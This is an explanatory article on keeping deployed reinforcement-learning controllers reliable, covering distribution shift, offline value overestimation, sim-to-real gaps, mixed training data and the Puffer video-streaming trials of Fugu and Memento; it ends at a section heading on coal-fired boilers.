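# Keeping deployed reinforcement-learning controllers reliable with live data, simulated rare events and human feedback

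## What a learned controller is and why it can fail after deployment

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. A thermostat, for example, switches the cooling on when the room gets too warm. Engineers have mostly written the rules for choosing actions by hand or derived them from physics. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the rule from experience instead. It tries actions, or reads records of actions that an earlier controller tried, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its rule to raise the score. Researchers call this rule a policy, and it is now usually a neural network.

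A controller never runs in quite the same conditions it was trained in, because equipment wears, customers change their habits, and simulators leave things out. One proposed remedy is to keep retraining the controller on a mix of live measurements from the real machine, simulated rare events, and corrections from people. We can judge whether this mix helps only if we know what goes wrong without it.

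### The control loop

Our running example is a cooling plant for large buildings, which chills water, pumps it through the buildings, and releases the collected heat outdoors through cooling towers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane put a learned controller in charge of two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a complex of shops, restaurants and flats.

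The loop runs once every five minutes. The controller receives the *state*, here 50 sensor readings such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It outputs an *action*, 12 numbers that switch equipment on or off and fix setpoints, which are the target values for simpler regulators inside the plant. The *reward* is the negative of the energy used over those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward. The plant then moves to a new state, which depends on the action, the weather and what people in the building are doing. The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

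The controller $\pi$ should collect as much reward as possible over time, not just in the next five minutes. The standard objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. (Luo and colleagues cut the sum off after a fixed time and added limits that the plant had to respect.) Many methods also learn a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Switching on a second chiller might cost energy now and save it over the afternoon. The reward covers only the next five minutes, while $Q$ is supposed to cover the afternoon too. Given an accurate $Q$, control is easy: pick the action with the highest value.

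*A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), describes three sources for the experience a controller learns from. Roboticists commonly train in a simulator and then move the finished controller to the hardware. Some train on the machine itself. Others use *offline reinforcement learning*, which means learning from stored records without trying any actions. The cooling plants had no accurate simulator, so Luo and colleagues used less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller and the data the new one produced while running. New data came in slowly, because five-minute steps give only about 300 samples a day, but the building's manager expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks.

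### Three kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations a controller trained on and those it meets in use. Grouping these differences by cause is helpful.

With *input shift* (also called covariate shift), the mix of situations changes but the plant responds to actions as before. For example, if the controller is trained on spring records and then runs through an August heat wave, it encounters combinations of outdoor humidity and building load that those records hardly contain, although $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is unchanged.

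In *dynamics shift*, a form of concept drift, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ itself changes. For example, scale, biofilm and dirt build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, so the same setting in the same weather gives less cooling. Cleaning them restores efficiency at once, and a controller that had adapted to the dirty machine then underestimates how much cooling each setting gives.

*Policy-induced shift* comes from the controller's own actions. In some situations the learned controller made the water going to the chillers' condensers colder than the old rules did. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers saved more than the towers added. The change also moved the plant away from the conditions in the old records, even though the weather and equipment had not changed. A controller trained only on those records would have had little data on the new conditions.

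*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) does not accept the third label. It reserves the word "shift" for a change in one of five mechanisms: how episodes start, how sensors report the state, how the hardware executes the controller, how the system responds, and how the reward arises. It treats the gap between stored data and a newly trained controller as an ordinary consequence of learning. By the same logic, a heat wave might not count as a shift if the climate that produced it is unchanged. This definition is sensible for assigning causes, but it matters less for deciding what data to collect, because the controller lacks examples whether or not the situation is called a shift.

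Their scheme does cover faulty measurement, which the threefold split misses. At the cooling plants, temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. A controller that sees only the readings can't easily distinguish this from dynamics shift. Wibowo and colleagues also report that, in published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which mechanism changed, and no method came first under every change. A claim that a controller is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless readers know which shift its developers tested.

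### Why feedback makes matters worse

A controller's mistake changes its own next input, which doesn't happen when a classifier mislabels a photograph. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) quantifies this difference using results that Ross and colleagues proved in 2011.

In a favourable setting, someone has labelled every recorded state with the best possible action, and the controller learns to copy those labels. On states like the recorded ones, it errs with probability $\epsilon$. The best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps is $C + H^2\epsilon$, where $C$ is a constant. The bound grows with $H^2$ because at any step the controller may slip into an unfamiliar state, and then may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. If the controller instead trains on correctly labelled states that it visits itself, the guarantee improves to $C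 + H\epsilon$.

One day at the cooling plant has 288 five-minute steps, so $H$ is 288. With an error rate of one in a thousand, $H\epsilon$ is about 0.3 mistakes and $H^2\epsilon$ is about 83. These are worst cases, and many real systems do better because a slightly wrong setpoint for five minutes often does no lasting harm. The $H\epsilon$ guarantee requires data from the states the controller reaches and someone who can say what it should have done there. This is probably the best theoretical argument for including live data and human corrections in the mixture.

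### Why stored records lead to overrated actions

Offline training has a further problem, and it arises before the controller has touched the machine. Many methods train the value function by moving $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that the records never contain. For those, $Q$ is a guess by the network. The guesses may be wrong in both directions, but the maximum selects the most flattering one. Suppose ten untried settings are all truly worth −100 and the guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest guess will then be about −85 on average. That surplus of 15 enters the target for the preceding state, and from there the target for the state before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*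 (2026) describes this as an error that bootstraps backward and contaminates other estimates.

A controller that learns while running the machine can correct such errors. It tries the overrated action, receives a lower reward than it expected, and lowers its estimate. A controller that learns only from stored records can't test the action during training, so the error remains.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested this on a simulated one-legged hopping robot in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Two learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same stream of data, but only one chose the robot's actions. The passive learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable while the active learner's were steady. Even when the data held a million steps from an already trained expert, the passive learner failed to learn the task. It soon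 drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

*SMAC* (2026) still describes value errors as the main problem of offline reinforcement learning and lists the usual defences: keep the controller's actions close to the recorded ones, keep unseen actions out of the targets, or lower the values of unseen actions. All of these involve trade-offs. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) points out that the harm comes from selecting the maximum value, not from uniformly inflated values, and that some unseen actions really are the best ones. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) adds that small datasets make value errors worse because they omit more actions and networks extrapolate less reliably.

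The cooling plants had small datasets, but a more awkward problem was that many actions never varied over the entire record, because the old controller followed fixed rules. Luo and colleagues found that a network trained on such data often predicted energy use from the state alone. Its prediction error looked fine because the actions in the records barely changed, so the ordinary accuracy check didn't reveal that the network was useless for choosing between actions.

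### A controller that failed on a laboratory bench

A simulator avoids the problem of missing actions because any action can be tried in it, but the simulator may be wrong. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of such errors on a standard teaching device, a motorised cart on a track that must balance a hinged pendulum upright. The state is the cart's position and speed and the pendulum's angle and angular speed. The action is a motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts. The controller earns a reward of 1 for each hundredth of a second that the cart is within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum is within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright.

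They trained the same small network with the same algorithm in two simulators, one using detailed equations of motion for their device and the other using the simplified version common in textbooks. The simplified version leaves out friction-like damping at the cart and hinge, omits some rotational energy, and replaces the curved equations with straight-line approximations near the upright position. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The controller trained in the simple simulator even balanced it in the detailed one, though the cart swung a little past its 0.2-metre limit.

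Each controller had five recorded runs on the real device. The controller trained in the simple simulator failed in three of them, although nobody touched the device in any of the five. In one the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, in another the cart left the track after about 4 seconds, and in the third the cart drifted away after almost 30 seconds. In the other two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook back and forth. The controller trained in the detailed simulator kept the pendulum up and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees, though more slowly from one side than the other.

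This is a dynamics shift, as defined above, and it is present from the start of deployment. To find its source, Xu and Tran calculated how strongly the simulated motion responds to small changes in each of 12 physical parameters. Cart damping ranked fifth with the controller that failed and ninth with the one that worked. Hinge damping and the motor's rotational inertia, which the simple simulator also lacked, had little effect with either controller. Xu and Tran infer that cart damping "may be one of the main reasons" for the failure, and they state this more firmly in their conclusion.

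The cautious wording seems right. The simple simulator differed from the detailed one in several ways at once, and Xu and Tran report no controller trained with only the cart damping removed, which would have shown whether damping was the cause. Their parameter values do make it a plausible one. Damping and a braking effect inside the motor both slow the cart in proportion to its speed, and damping accounts for roughly two fifths of the total. So the cart in the simple simulator had much less drag than the real one.

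The failure was hard to predict from the study's first simulations. The controller trained in the simple simulator steadied the pendulum, though more slowly than the one trained in the detailed simulator, and its behaviour changed only slightly when it was moved to the detailed simulator. Its weakness became much clearer when Xu and Tran simulated 80,979 more varied starts in the detailed model. The controller trained in the detailed simulator stabilised 57% of them, and the other stabilised 20%. The weaker controller managed 33% in the simple simulator, where it had trained. Xu and Tran concentrated the sample around starts that had already worked, so the percentages are useful for comparing the controllers but aren't general success rates.

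### What each ingredient can supply

Live data would have exposed the pendulum problem in seconds. They come from the machine as it is today, including its dirt and drifting sensors, and they contain events at their real frequencies, so they include few examples of rare events. If a chiller fails for one hour a year, only 12 of that year's 105,120 five-minute samples show the failure. Waiting for more failures is slow, and causing them on purpose is expensive or dangerous.

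A simulator can produce a thousand chiller failures overnight, each with different weather and a different response. But they all carry the simulator's errors, which are likely to be worst and hardest to notice for rare events, because engineers have few measurements of those events to check the model against.

People contribute judgement that neither live data nor simulation contains. Luo and colleagues noticed that a facility manager could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but found it very hard to write down all the rules in advance. The project had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings, which together sometimes left no permissible action. This suggests using people to correct particular cases rather than to specify everything beforehand. But data from people are slow to gather. For *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, a study of robots that learn from demonstrations,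 Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 50 human demonstrations per task for a robot arm and 20 per task for a humanoid. The simulated dataset for the arm held 3,000 demonstrations per task, which software had generated from 50 human originals.

### The mixed training loss

The simplest way to combine simulated and live data is to add up the training errors on each, with a weight:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}(\theta).$$

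Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are the average errors on simulated and real samples, and $\alpha$ is the *simulated share*. Maddukuri and colleagues apply this weight by drawing each training sample from the simulated set with probability $\alpha$ and from the real set otherwise. Without such a weight, the larger set dominates training. The simulated set for their robot arm had 72,000 demonstrations, so pooling it with 50 real ones and drawing uniformly at random would give a simulated share of 99.9%.

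The meaning of $\alpha$ varies between papers. *HyperSim* (2026) uses $\alpha = 1$ for simulation only, while *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) uses it for real data only, so $\alpha = 0.75$ in the 2025 paper means a simulated share of 0.25.

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning also average different errors. In imitation learning, the error measures how far the controller's action is from the demonstrated one, and human corrections can be added as further demonstrations. This loss can't make explicit use of rewards, a limitation that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) aims to fix. In reinforcement learning, the error is typically the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) points out that including any simulated data in this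 average pulls $Q$ towards the simulator's mistakes.

A short calculation gives the size of the pull. Let $d_{\text{sim}}$ and $d_{\text{real}}$ be how often a given state and action occur in each dataset, and $y_{\text{sim}}$ and $y_{\text{real}}$ the average targets there. If the network is flexible enough to fit every case separately, the mixed loss is smallest at

$$Q = \frac{\alpha\, d_{\text{sim}}\, y_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{real}}\, y_{\text{real}}}{\alpha\, d_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\, d_{\text{real}}}.$$

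An ordinary afternoon might appear equally often in both datasets, with a true value of −100 and a simulated value of −80. At a share of one half, the controller then learns −90, and no amount of extra data of either kind will change that. For a chiller failure that is missing from the live data, $d_{\text{real}}$ is zero and $Q$ equals the simulated value whatever the share. If the simulator generates only failures, $d_{\text{sim}}$ is zero for the ordinary afternoon, and the controller learns its value from live data alone. Which situations are simulated therefore matters at least as much as how many.

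The separation is never perfect, because networks generalise from one situation to another and targets pass errors backward from failures to the ordinary states that precede them. A simulator that makes failures follow ordinary states too often will make those states look worse than they are, unless importance weights (an event's real probability divided by its probability in training) correct for this. Hemo and colleagues report that plain mixing still works surprisingly well, provided someone tunes the share carefully, but that it is bound to fail once the simulator is badly wrong.

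## Video streaming: training in simulation against training on live traffic

Video streaming allows an unusually direct comparison of simulated and live training data. A streaming site can randomly assign viewers to different controllers and record every time the video freezes, and a bad decision only briefly annoys the viewer. Researchers at Stanford and ETH Zurich have used one such site to compare controllers trained in simulation with those trained on the site's own traffic, and to find out which traffic is worth keeping for retraining.

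### Choosing the next chunk

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The controller picks a version of each chunk before sending it, a task known as bitrate selection. Chunks that arrive early wait in a buffer on the viewer's device. If the connection slows while a large chunk is arriving, the buffer runs empty and the picture freezes, or *stalls*, until more video arrives. Smaller versions make stalls less likely but look worse.

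Stanford runs Puffer, a free website that streams live television to anyone who signs up. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which the site randomly assigned each visit to one of five controllers, without telling viewers which. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video.

Most of the controllers in the trial tried to maximise a score of this form for each chunk $i$:

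$$\text{score}_i = q_i - \lambda\,|q_i - q_{i-1}| - \mu \max(T_i - B_i,\ 0).$$

Here $q_i$ is the picture quality in decibels, computed by comparing the compressed picture with the original. $T_i$ is the number of seconds the chunk takes to arrive and $B_i$ is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, so the last term is the length of the stall. Yan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 100. A half-second stall therefore lowers the score by 50 points, while the average picture quality of the five controllers differed by less than 1 decibel. The controller has every value in this formula except $T_i$ when it chooses.

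### How the controllers work

The simplest controller in the trial is a *buffer rule* with no learned parts. It sets a limit on chunk size that rises with the amount of video in the buffer, and sends the best-looking version of each chunk under that limit.

*Pensieve* is a reinforcement-learning controller whose neural network picks a version directly from recent measurements. It learned in a simulator that replays recorded download speeds. For the trial, Yan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 simulated videos and on speed records from Norway and from the FCC, the US communications regulator. They asked Pensieve's developers for advice, trained six variants, and kept the one that did best on a few real networks.

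*Fugu*, which Yan and colleagues designed, uses a neural network to predict how long a proposed chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional planner to choose which chunk to send based on those predictions. The network takes the sizes and arrival times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed one, and statistics from the server's network software, such as the round-trip delay. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of arrival time, the last of which covers everything above 9.75 seconds.

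The planner uses *model-predictive control*, which means predicting the effects of actions a few steps ahead and repeating this at every step. It finds the versions of the next five chunks with the highest expected total score, sends the first, and then plans again. It does this by working backward through

$$v_i(B_i, q_{i-1}) = \max_{s} \sum_{t} \Pr(T_i = t \mid s)\,\big[\text{score}_i + v_{i+1}(B_{i+1}, q_i)\big],$$

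where $s$ is the version sent and $v_i$ is the best expected score from chunk $i$ to the end of the plan. This resembles the value function in reinforcement learning, but Fugu computes it afresh for every chunk and looks only about ten seconds ahead. Fugu is therefore not a reinforcement-learning controller. It learns nothing from rewards, only how long chunks take.

The probabilities matter because long delays are rare but heavily penalized. Suppose the buffer holds 2 seconds of video, and a large chunk will probably arrive in 1 second but has a 5% chance of taking 4. A planner that uses only the most likely time predicts no stall. Fugu's planner calculates an expected stall of 0.1 seconds, a penalty of 10 points, and would probably send a smaller chunk. When Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu that predicted a single time, it stalled five times as much.

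The two remaining controllers use similar planners but replace the neural network with the harmonic mean of the last five download speeds. One plans more cautiously than the other.

### What the trial found

| Controller | Source of training data | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | live traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| Planner with speed formula | none | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
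| Buffer rule | none | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Cautious planner with speed formula | none | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

At these rates, an hour of viewing includes about 5 seconds of stalling with Fugu, 6 with Pensieve and 7 with the buffer rule. Fugu had the best picture and stalled less than every controller except the cautious planner, which gave up 0.6 decibels of picture quality to stall less. Pensieve had a worse picture than the buffer rule and stalled slightly less, but the difference in stalling could be due to chance.

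Pensieve's poor results may not be due to its training in simulation. The other four controllers had data on the picture quality of every version of every upcoming chunk, and Pensieve did not. Its reward was also based on bitrate, the amount of data per second, instead of picture quality. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might do better with the missing information. But the different reward can't fully explain the results, because the buffer rule beat Pensieve on bitrate too.

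A second version of Fugu, with the same design but different training data, allows a cleaner comparison. Yan and colleagues trained it in an *emulator*, which runs the real streaming software over an artificial connection. The emulator varied the download speed according to the FCC records and added a fixed 40-millisecond delay to the traffic that its artificial viewers sent. They ran this version on Puffer alongside the other controllers for about two months in early 2019. Its performance, which they call "horrible", was far worse than that of every other controller, including the live-trained Fugu.

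The two versions differed in their data, so the data must be responsible, but it differed in two ways. The FCC speeds had a markedly different distribution from the speeds on Puffer, which is an input shift. The emulator also left out much of how real connections behave, such as competing traffic and changing delays, which is a dynamics shift. The fixed delay may have especially harmed Fugu, because its network takes delay measurements as inputs and would have seen little of their natural variation.

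In January 2020, Yan and colleagues tested a version of Pensieve trained on network speeds recorded on Puffer itself. This removed most of the difference in speeds between training and live use, but training still took place in the simulator, where the speed follows the recording regardless of the size of the chunk the controller sends. The new version did better than the old one but still significantly worse than both the buffer rule and Fugu. Training on Puffer's speeds therefore helped, but it did not make up for the simulator's other errors and Pensieve's handicaps.

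### Why Fugu could learn from live traffic

Training Pensieve on real viewers would have taken a very long time. A reinforcement-learning controller improves by varying its actions slightly and measuring whether the reward changes. On Puffer the reward is extremely noisy, since only 4% of streams had any stall. Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. Fugu's predictor avoids this problem because each prediction can be checked against the time the chunk actually took to send.

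Live data alone were not enough, though. When Yan and colleagues fitted a linear predictor to the same live traffic, video stalled 2.5 times as much as with the neural network.

The noise also makes the results hard to judge, and estimates of Fugu's advantage shrank in later reports. *Continual learning improves Internet video streaming* covered nine days in January 2019, with less than one year of video in total across all the controllers, and reported that Fugu stalled 5 to 13 times less than the others. The preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) used seven months of trial data and reported stall rates of 0.12% for Fugu and 0.10% to 0.25% for the others. In the final version, which uses more data and corrects some bugs in the analysis, Fugu's largest advantage is a factor of 1.7.

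### Daily retraining made little difference

Fugu retrained its predictor every night on a random sample of the previous 14 days of traffic, weighted toward recent days. To check whether this helped, Yan and colleagues kept copies of the predictor from February, March, April and May 2019 and ran them against the daily version later that year. Across 10.7 years of streamed video, they found no benefit from daily retraining.

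The February copy stayed on the site, so the comparison could continue. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever (2024) analysed almost 900 days of it in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning*. Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and cut stalling by 4.17%, but the effect on stalling varied widely. The version retrained daily stalled half as much as the old copy in some months and twice as much in others.

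One explanation is that little on Puffer had changed, so new data could hardly help. Another, from Dietmüller and colleagues, is that most of the new data were of the wrong kind. Most streams run smoothly and look alike, so a random sample contains a huge number of near-identical easy cases and only a few of the difficult ones that cause stalls. In their tests, doubling the sample from one million to two million made almost no difference because the proportion of difficult cases stayed the same.

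### How Memento picks its samples

Their alternative, *Memento*, keeps one million samples in memory, chosen to cover as many kinds of traffic as possible. Each sample is one past chunk, with the measurements from before it was sent and the time it took to arrive. Puffer produces more than a million new samples a day, so Memento has to discard most of them or remove old ones to make room.

**Distances between batches.** Comparing every sample with every other would take too long, so Memento first groups similar samples into batches of 256. It then runs the samples through Fugu's current predictor and averages the predicted probabilities within each batch. This gives one distribution $P$ over the 21 time ranges per batch, and Memento measures how far apart two batches are with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*:

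$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If every chunk in one batch should arrive fast, and another batch has a tenth of the probability on a slow arrival, the distance between them is 0.23, which is large for such a small difference in the averages. Dietmüller and colleagues also tried distances between batch averages, but these worked no better than random selection because averaging hides the few unusual samples. Memento repeats the calculation with the actual arrival times, so each pair of batches has two distances.

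**Density.** Memento next estimates how crowded the surroundings of each batch $b$ are:

$$\hat\rho(b) = \frac{1}{n\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-d(b,\,b_j)^2/(2h^2)}.$$

The sum runs over all $n$ batches $b_1, \dots, b_n$ and gives nearby batches more weight. The width $h$ is 0.1, so a batch at distance 0.23 gets only about 7% as much weight as an identical one. Memento computes one density for each batch from the predictions and another from the actual times, then uses the lower of the two, so a batch counts as rare if either its predictions or its outcomes are unusual.

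Memento removes batches one at a time until a million samples remain. The probability that a batch is removed next is proportional to $e^{\hat\rho(b)/T}$, where $\hat\rho(b)$ is the batch's density and the *temperature* $T$ is 0.01. If two batches have densities of 0.05 and 0.02, the denser one is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to be removed. Memento updates the densities after each removal, so the remaining batches in that region become less likely to be removed. The choice is random because measurement errors and freak events also look rare, and they would never leave the memory if Memento always kept the rarest batches.

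In its last step, Memento decides whether to retrain the predictor by comparing its current memory with the one used for the latest retraining. It adds up the density that the current batches have gained since then and divides the sum by their total density. The result is 0 if the memory covers the same kinds of traffic as before and 1 if it covers entirely different kinds. Memento retrains the predictor when the result reaches 0.1.

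This procedure suits input shift well, because a new kind of traffic, such as the first viewers on satellite connections, falls in an empty region and is likely to stay in memory. Dynamics shift is harder to handle, because if the network changes so that old samples no longer reflect how it behaves, Memento cannot detect this directly, and it keeps the rare samples longest. Dietmüller and colleagues accept this because wrongly discarding rare samples would also be harmful. They found that some rare patterns on Puffer disappear and later return for a few days.

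### Results, and the cost of keeping too many rare samples

Memento ran on Puffer for 292 days from October 2022, covering about 10.8 years of video. Dietmüller and colleagues compared it with the predictor from February 2019. Video stalled for 0.20% of the time with Memento and 0.24% with the old predictor, a 14% reduction when calculated from the unrounded figures. Picture quality was 17.12 decibels with Memento and 17.14 with the old predictor. Memento retrained seven times, including four times in the first eight days, while its memory was filling with new material.

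A second version, with the temperature set to zero, always discarded the most crowded batch. It stalled about as little as standard Memento, but its picture quality fell to 16.39 decibels, and it retrained 14 times because its memory kept filling with rarer and rarer samples, which triggered the retraining rule. In an earlier deployment, this version lost more than 30% of its picture quality, but Dietmüller and colleagues later found that a bug had stopped it from using the current predictor's outputs, so the milder result is more reliable.

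Dietmüller and colleagues tested selecting training samples by prediction error, which seems like a natural way to find the difficult cases. From five million samples, they kept the million with the highest error, retrained the predictor on those, and measured the error on all five million again. Predictions improved for the difficult samples but got worse for most of the others. The predictor had already been accurate on ordinary samples, so the selection removed them from the training set, and the retrained network became less accurate on ordinary traffic, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*.

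Selecting by density is less vulnerable because it depends on a sample's neighbours. An ordinary sample is safe to drop while thousands like it remain, and it becomes less likely to be dropped as their number falls. Selecting by error scores each sample separately, so it can remove every ordinary one. A version of error-based selection that kept some low-error samples at random achieved at best about half of Memento's improvement on difficult cases, and small changes in its settings made it much worse.

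Because Memento selects partly by how long chunks actually took to arrive, slow arrivals make up a larger share of its memory than of real traffic. It doesn't correct for this with importance weights, so the predictor may come to expect slow arrivals too often. Dietmüller and colleagues report that most prediction errors are overestimates, which makes the planner cautious. Caution alone can reduce stalls, as the cautious planner in the 2019 trial showed. But that planner lost 0.6 decibels of quality and Memento lost only 0.02, so Memento's predictions of difficult cases were probably better too.

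All of Memento's rare samples come from real viewers, so the experiment tests the effect of emphasizing rare events without introducing a simulator's errors. Without a simulator, however, Memento can keep a rare event only after it has occurred. That is acceptable when the event is a frozen picture, but developers of self-driving cars can't wait for collisions, so they simulate rare events instead.

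### How much the stalling figures can bear

Yan and colleagues warned that even a 20% difference in stalling could be undetectable with a year of video per controller. In slides for the conference talk, Yan (2020) wrote that detecting a difference of that size would require two years of video per controller. A 14% reduction is smaller, so it needs to be checked against these figures.

In the 2019 trial, stall rates had 95% margins of error of 13% to 21% for controllers with at least 2.5 years of video each. These margins shrink with the square root of the amount of data. If traffic was equally variable in 2022, 10.8 years of video would give margins of about 6% to 10% on each rate, and 9% to 14% on the difference between two. Memento's 14% reduction in stalling is at or just beyond the top of that last range, so it is probably real, but it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a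 quarter. By the same calculation, it would take at least 50 years of video per version to confirm that daily retraining cuts stalling by 4%.

Dietmüller and colleagues also say that Memento reduced stalling 3.5 times as much as daily retraining on random samples. This ratio compares Memento's gain in 2022 and 2023 with daily retraining's gain in earlier years, because Puffer stopped running the daily version 17 days after Memento's deployment began. Both gains are relative to the February 2019 predictor, which was more than three and a half years old when Memento started. If that predictor had become less accurate by then, any retrained version would have looked good beside it, including one retrained on random samples.

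They partly fill this gap by replaying stored traffic. In three separate six-month periods, they retrained one predictor weekly on Memento's selection and another on random samples from the same period. The predictor trained on Memento's selection did better on the most difficult cases in all three periods, which is good evidence that the selection matters and not just the freshness of the data. But a replay can only score predictions, and better predictions reduce stalls only weakly because the planner already compensates for many small errors. The replays are therefore only indirect evidence that Memento prevents more stalls than random retraining.

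### Must a deployed controller keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a predictor that was still competitive years after its training. They assume that the world is too complicated for the controller to find the best policy in any finite training period, and that a reward signal remains available after deployment. Under these conditions some improvement is always possible, so a controller that stops learning gives up performance.

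They list four reasons why the conditions a controller faces keep changing: its own actions alter the situation, the environment changes for outside reasons, its owners change their goals, and unforeseen situations arise. Their examples include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers. It updates its model from users' reactions every one and a half to two hours, and its developers reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, a system that continually learned how to match drivers with passengers brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

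These results are impressive, but they don't show how often a system needs to learn. That would require comparing Cursor Tab's model with the same model updated monthly, and Behdin and colleagues give no such comparison for either company. Puffer did make such a comparison, and frequent updates made almost no difference.

However, Puffer might be an easy case. Yan and colleagues suggest that its audience may not have changed much. Fugu also adapts without retraining, because its network takes data on the last eight chunks as input and its planner makes a new plan for each chunk. Even a frozen predictor used this way can respond to a slowing connection within seconds. A frozen policy that had learned actions suited to one set of conditions might become outdated sooner.

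Behdin and colleagues anticipate the objection that periodic retraining is already a form of continual learning. They agree, provided that the system determines when to retrain without an engineer. Memento meets this condition, and it retrained three times in its last nine months. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly performance declines without updates. Their checklist for practitioners includes whether performance degrades without intervention, and nobody has clearly shown that it does on Puffer.

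Continual learning can also do harm. In *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It* (2022), Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues simulated a service that sends a duplicate of any slow request to a second server. The controller chose how long to wait before sending the duplicate, and the best wait changed with the workload. A controller trained beforehand on a different workload had delays up to 188% longer than one trained for the current workload, which supports further learning. But a controller that learned on the running system sometimes tried waits so bad that delays grew without limit.

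Hamadanian and colleagues fixed this by switching to a safe default rule whenever delays passed a threshold. But when an earlier workload came back, the controller had forgotten how to handle it, so they trained a separate policy for each workload and added a detector to choose between them. Memento addresses the same forgetting by keeping old samples. Hamadanian and colleagues also tried a version of this, but found it less robust than separate policies.

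### Adjusting actions without retraining

The problem is worse for video calls, because callers notice a bad decision at once and operators are unwilling to let a controller experiment. *Streetwise Agents* (Soni, Das and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, describes a way to correct a controller's actions while it runs, without changing the controller itself. The controller estimates how much data the connection can carry, and was trained by offline reinforcement learning on records of Microsoft Teams calls. It fails when the network behaves in ways that the records don't cover.

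Streetwise adds a second neural network, an *autoencoder*, which learns to compress and reconstruct short sequences of states and actions from the same records. It reconstructs familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error $\rho$ serves as a measure of how unusual the present situation is. Streetwise then replaces the controller's action $a$ with

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\rho\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

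where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $\nabla_a Q$ is the direction in which the value function rises fastest. In familiar situations the correction should be close to zero. In strange ones the action moves towards whatever the value function rates more highly.

Soni and colleagues tested this on emulated calls over 11 types of network, with 30 calls per type for each method. They estimated video quality on a scale from 0 to 5. The largest improvement over the unadjusted controller was 18%, on a network that lost data at random. When data was lost in bursts, the improvement was at most 2.6%.

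Some of the improvement probably has little to do with disturbances. Even on one perfectly stable network, quality rose by 13%, from 3.19 to 3.60. The original controller seems to have been mediocre there, and following the value function improved it. A simpler method that always steps in the direction of $\nabla_a Q$, without measuring unfamiliarity, scored almost the same on that network and came within 2% of Streetwise on most of the others.

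The design also relies on the value function where it has the least data. As the previous section explained, offline training tends to overrate actions that are missing from the records. Soni and colleagues argue that the value function extrapolates better than the policy, and their call results are consistent with that. Their tests on simulated walking robots show the risk. On a two-legged runner trained on expert records, the simpler method with a large step cut the score from 31 to 8. Streetwise left the score at 31, so its smaller, variable steps brought no benefit, but they appear to have avoided the damage.

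## Coal-fired boilers: filtering simulated data before mixing it with plant records

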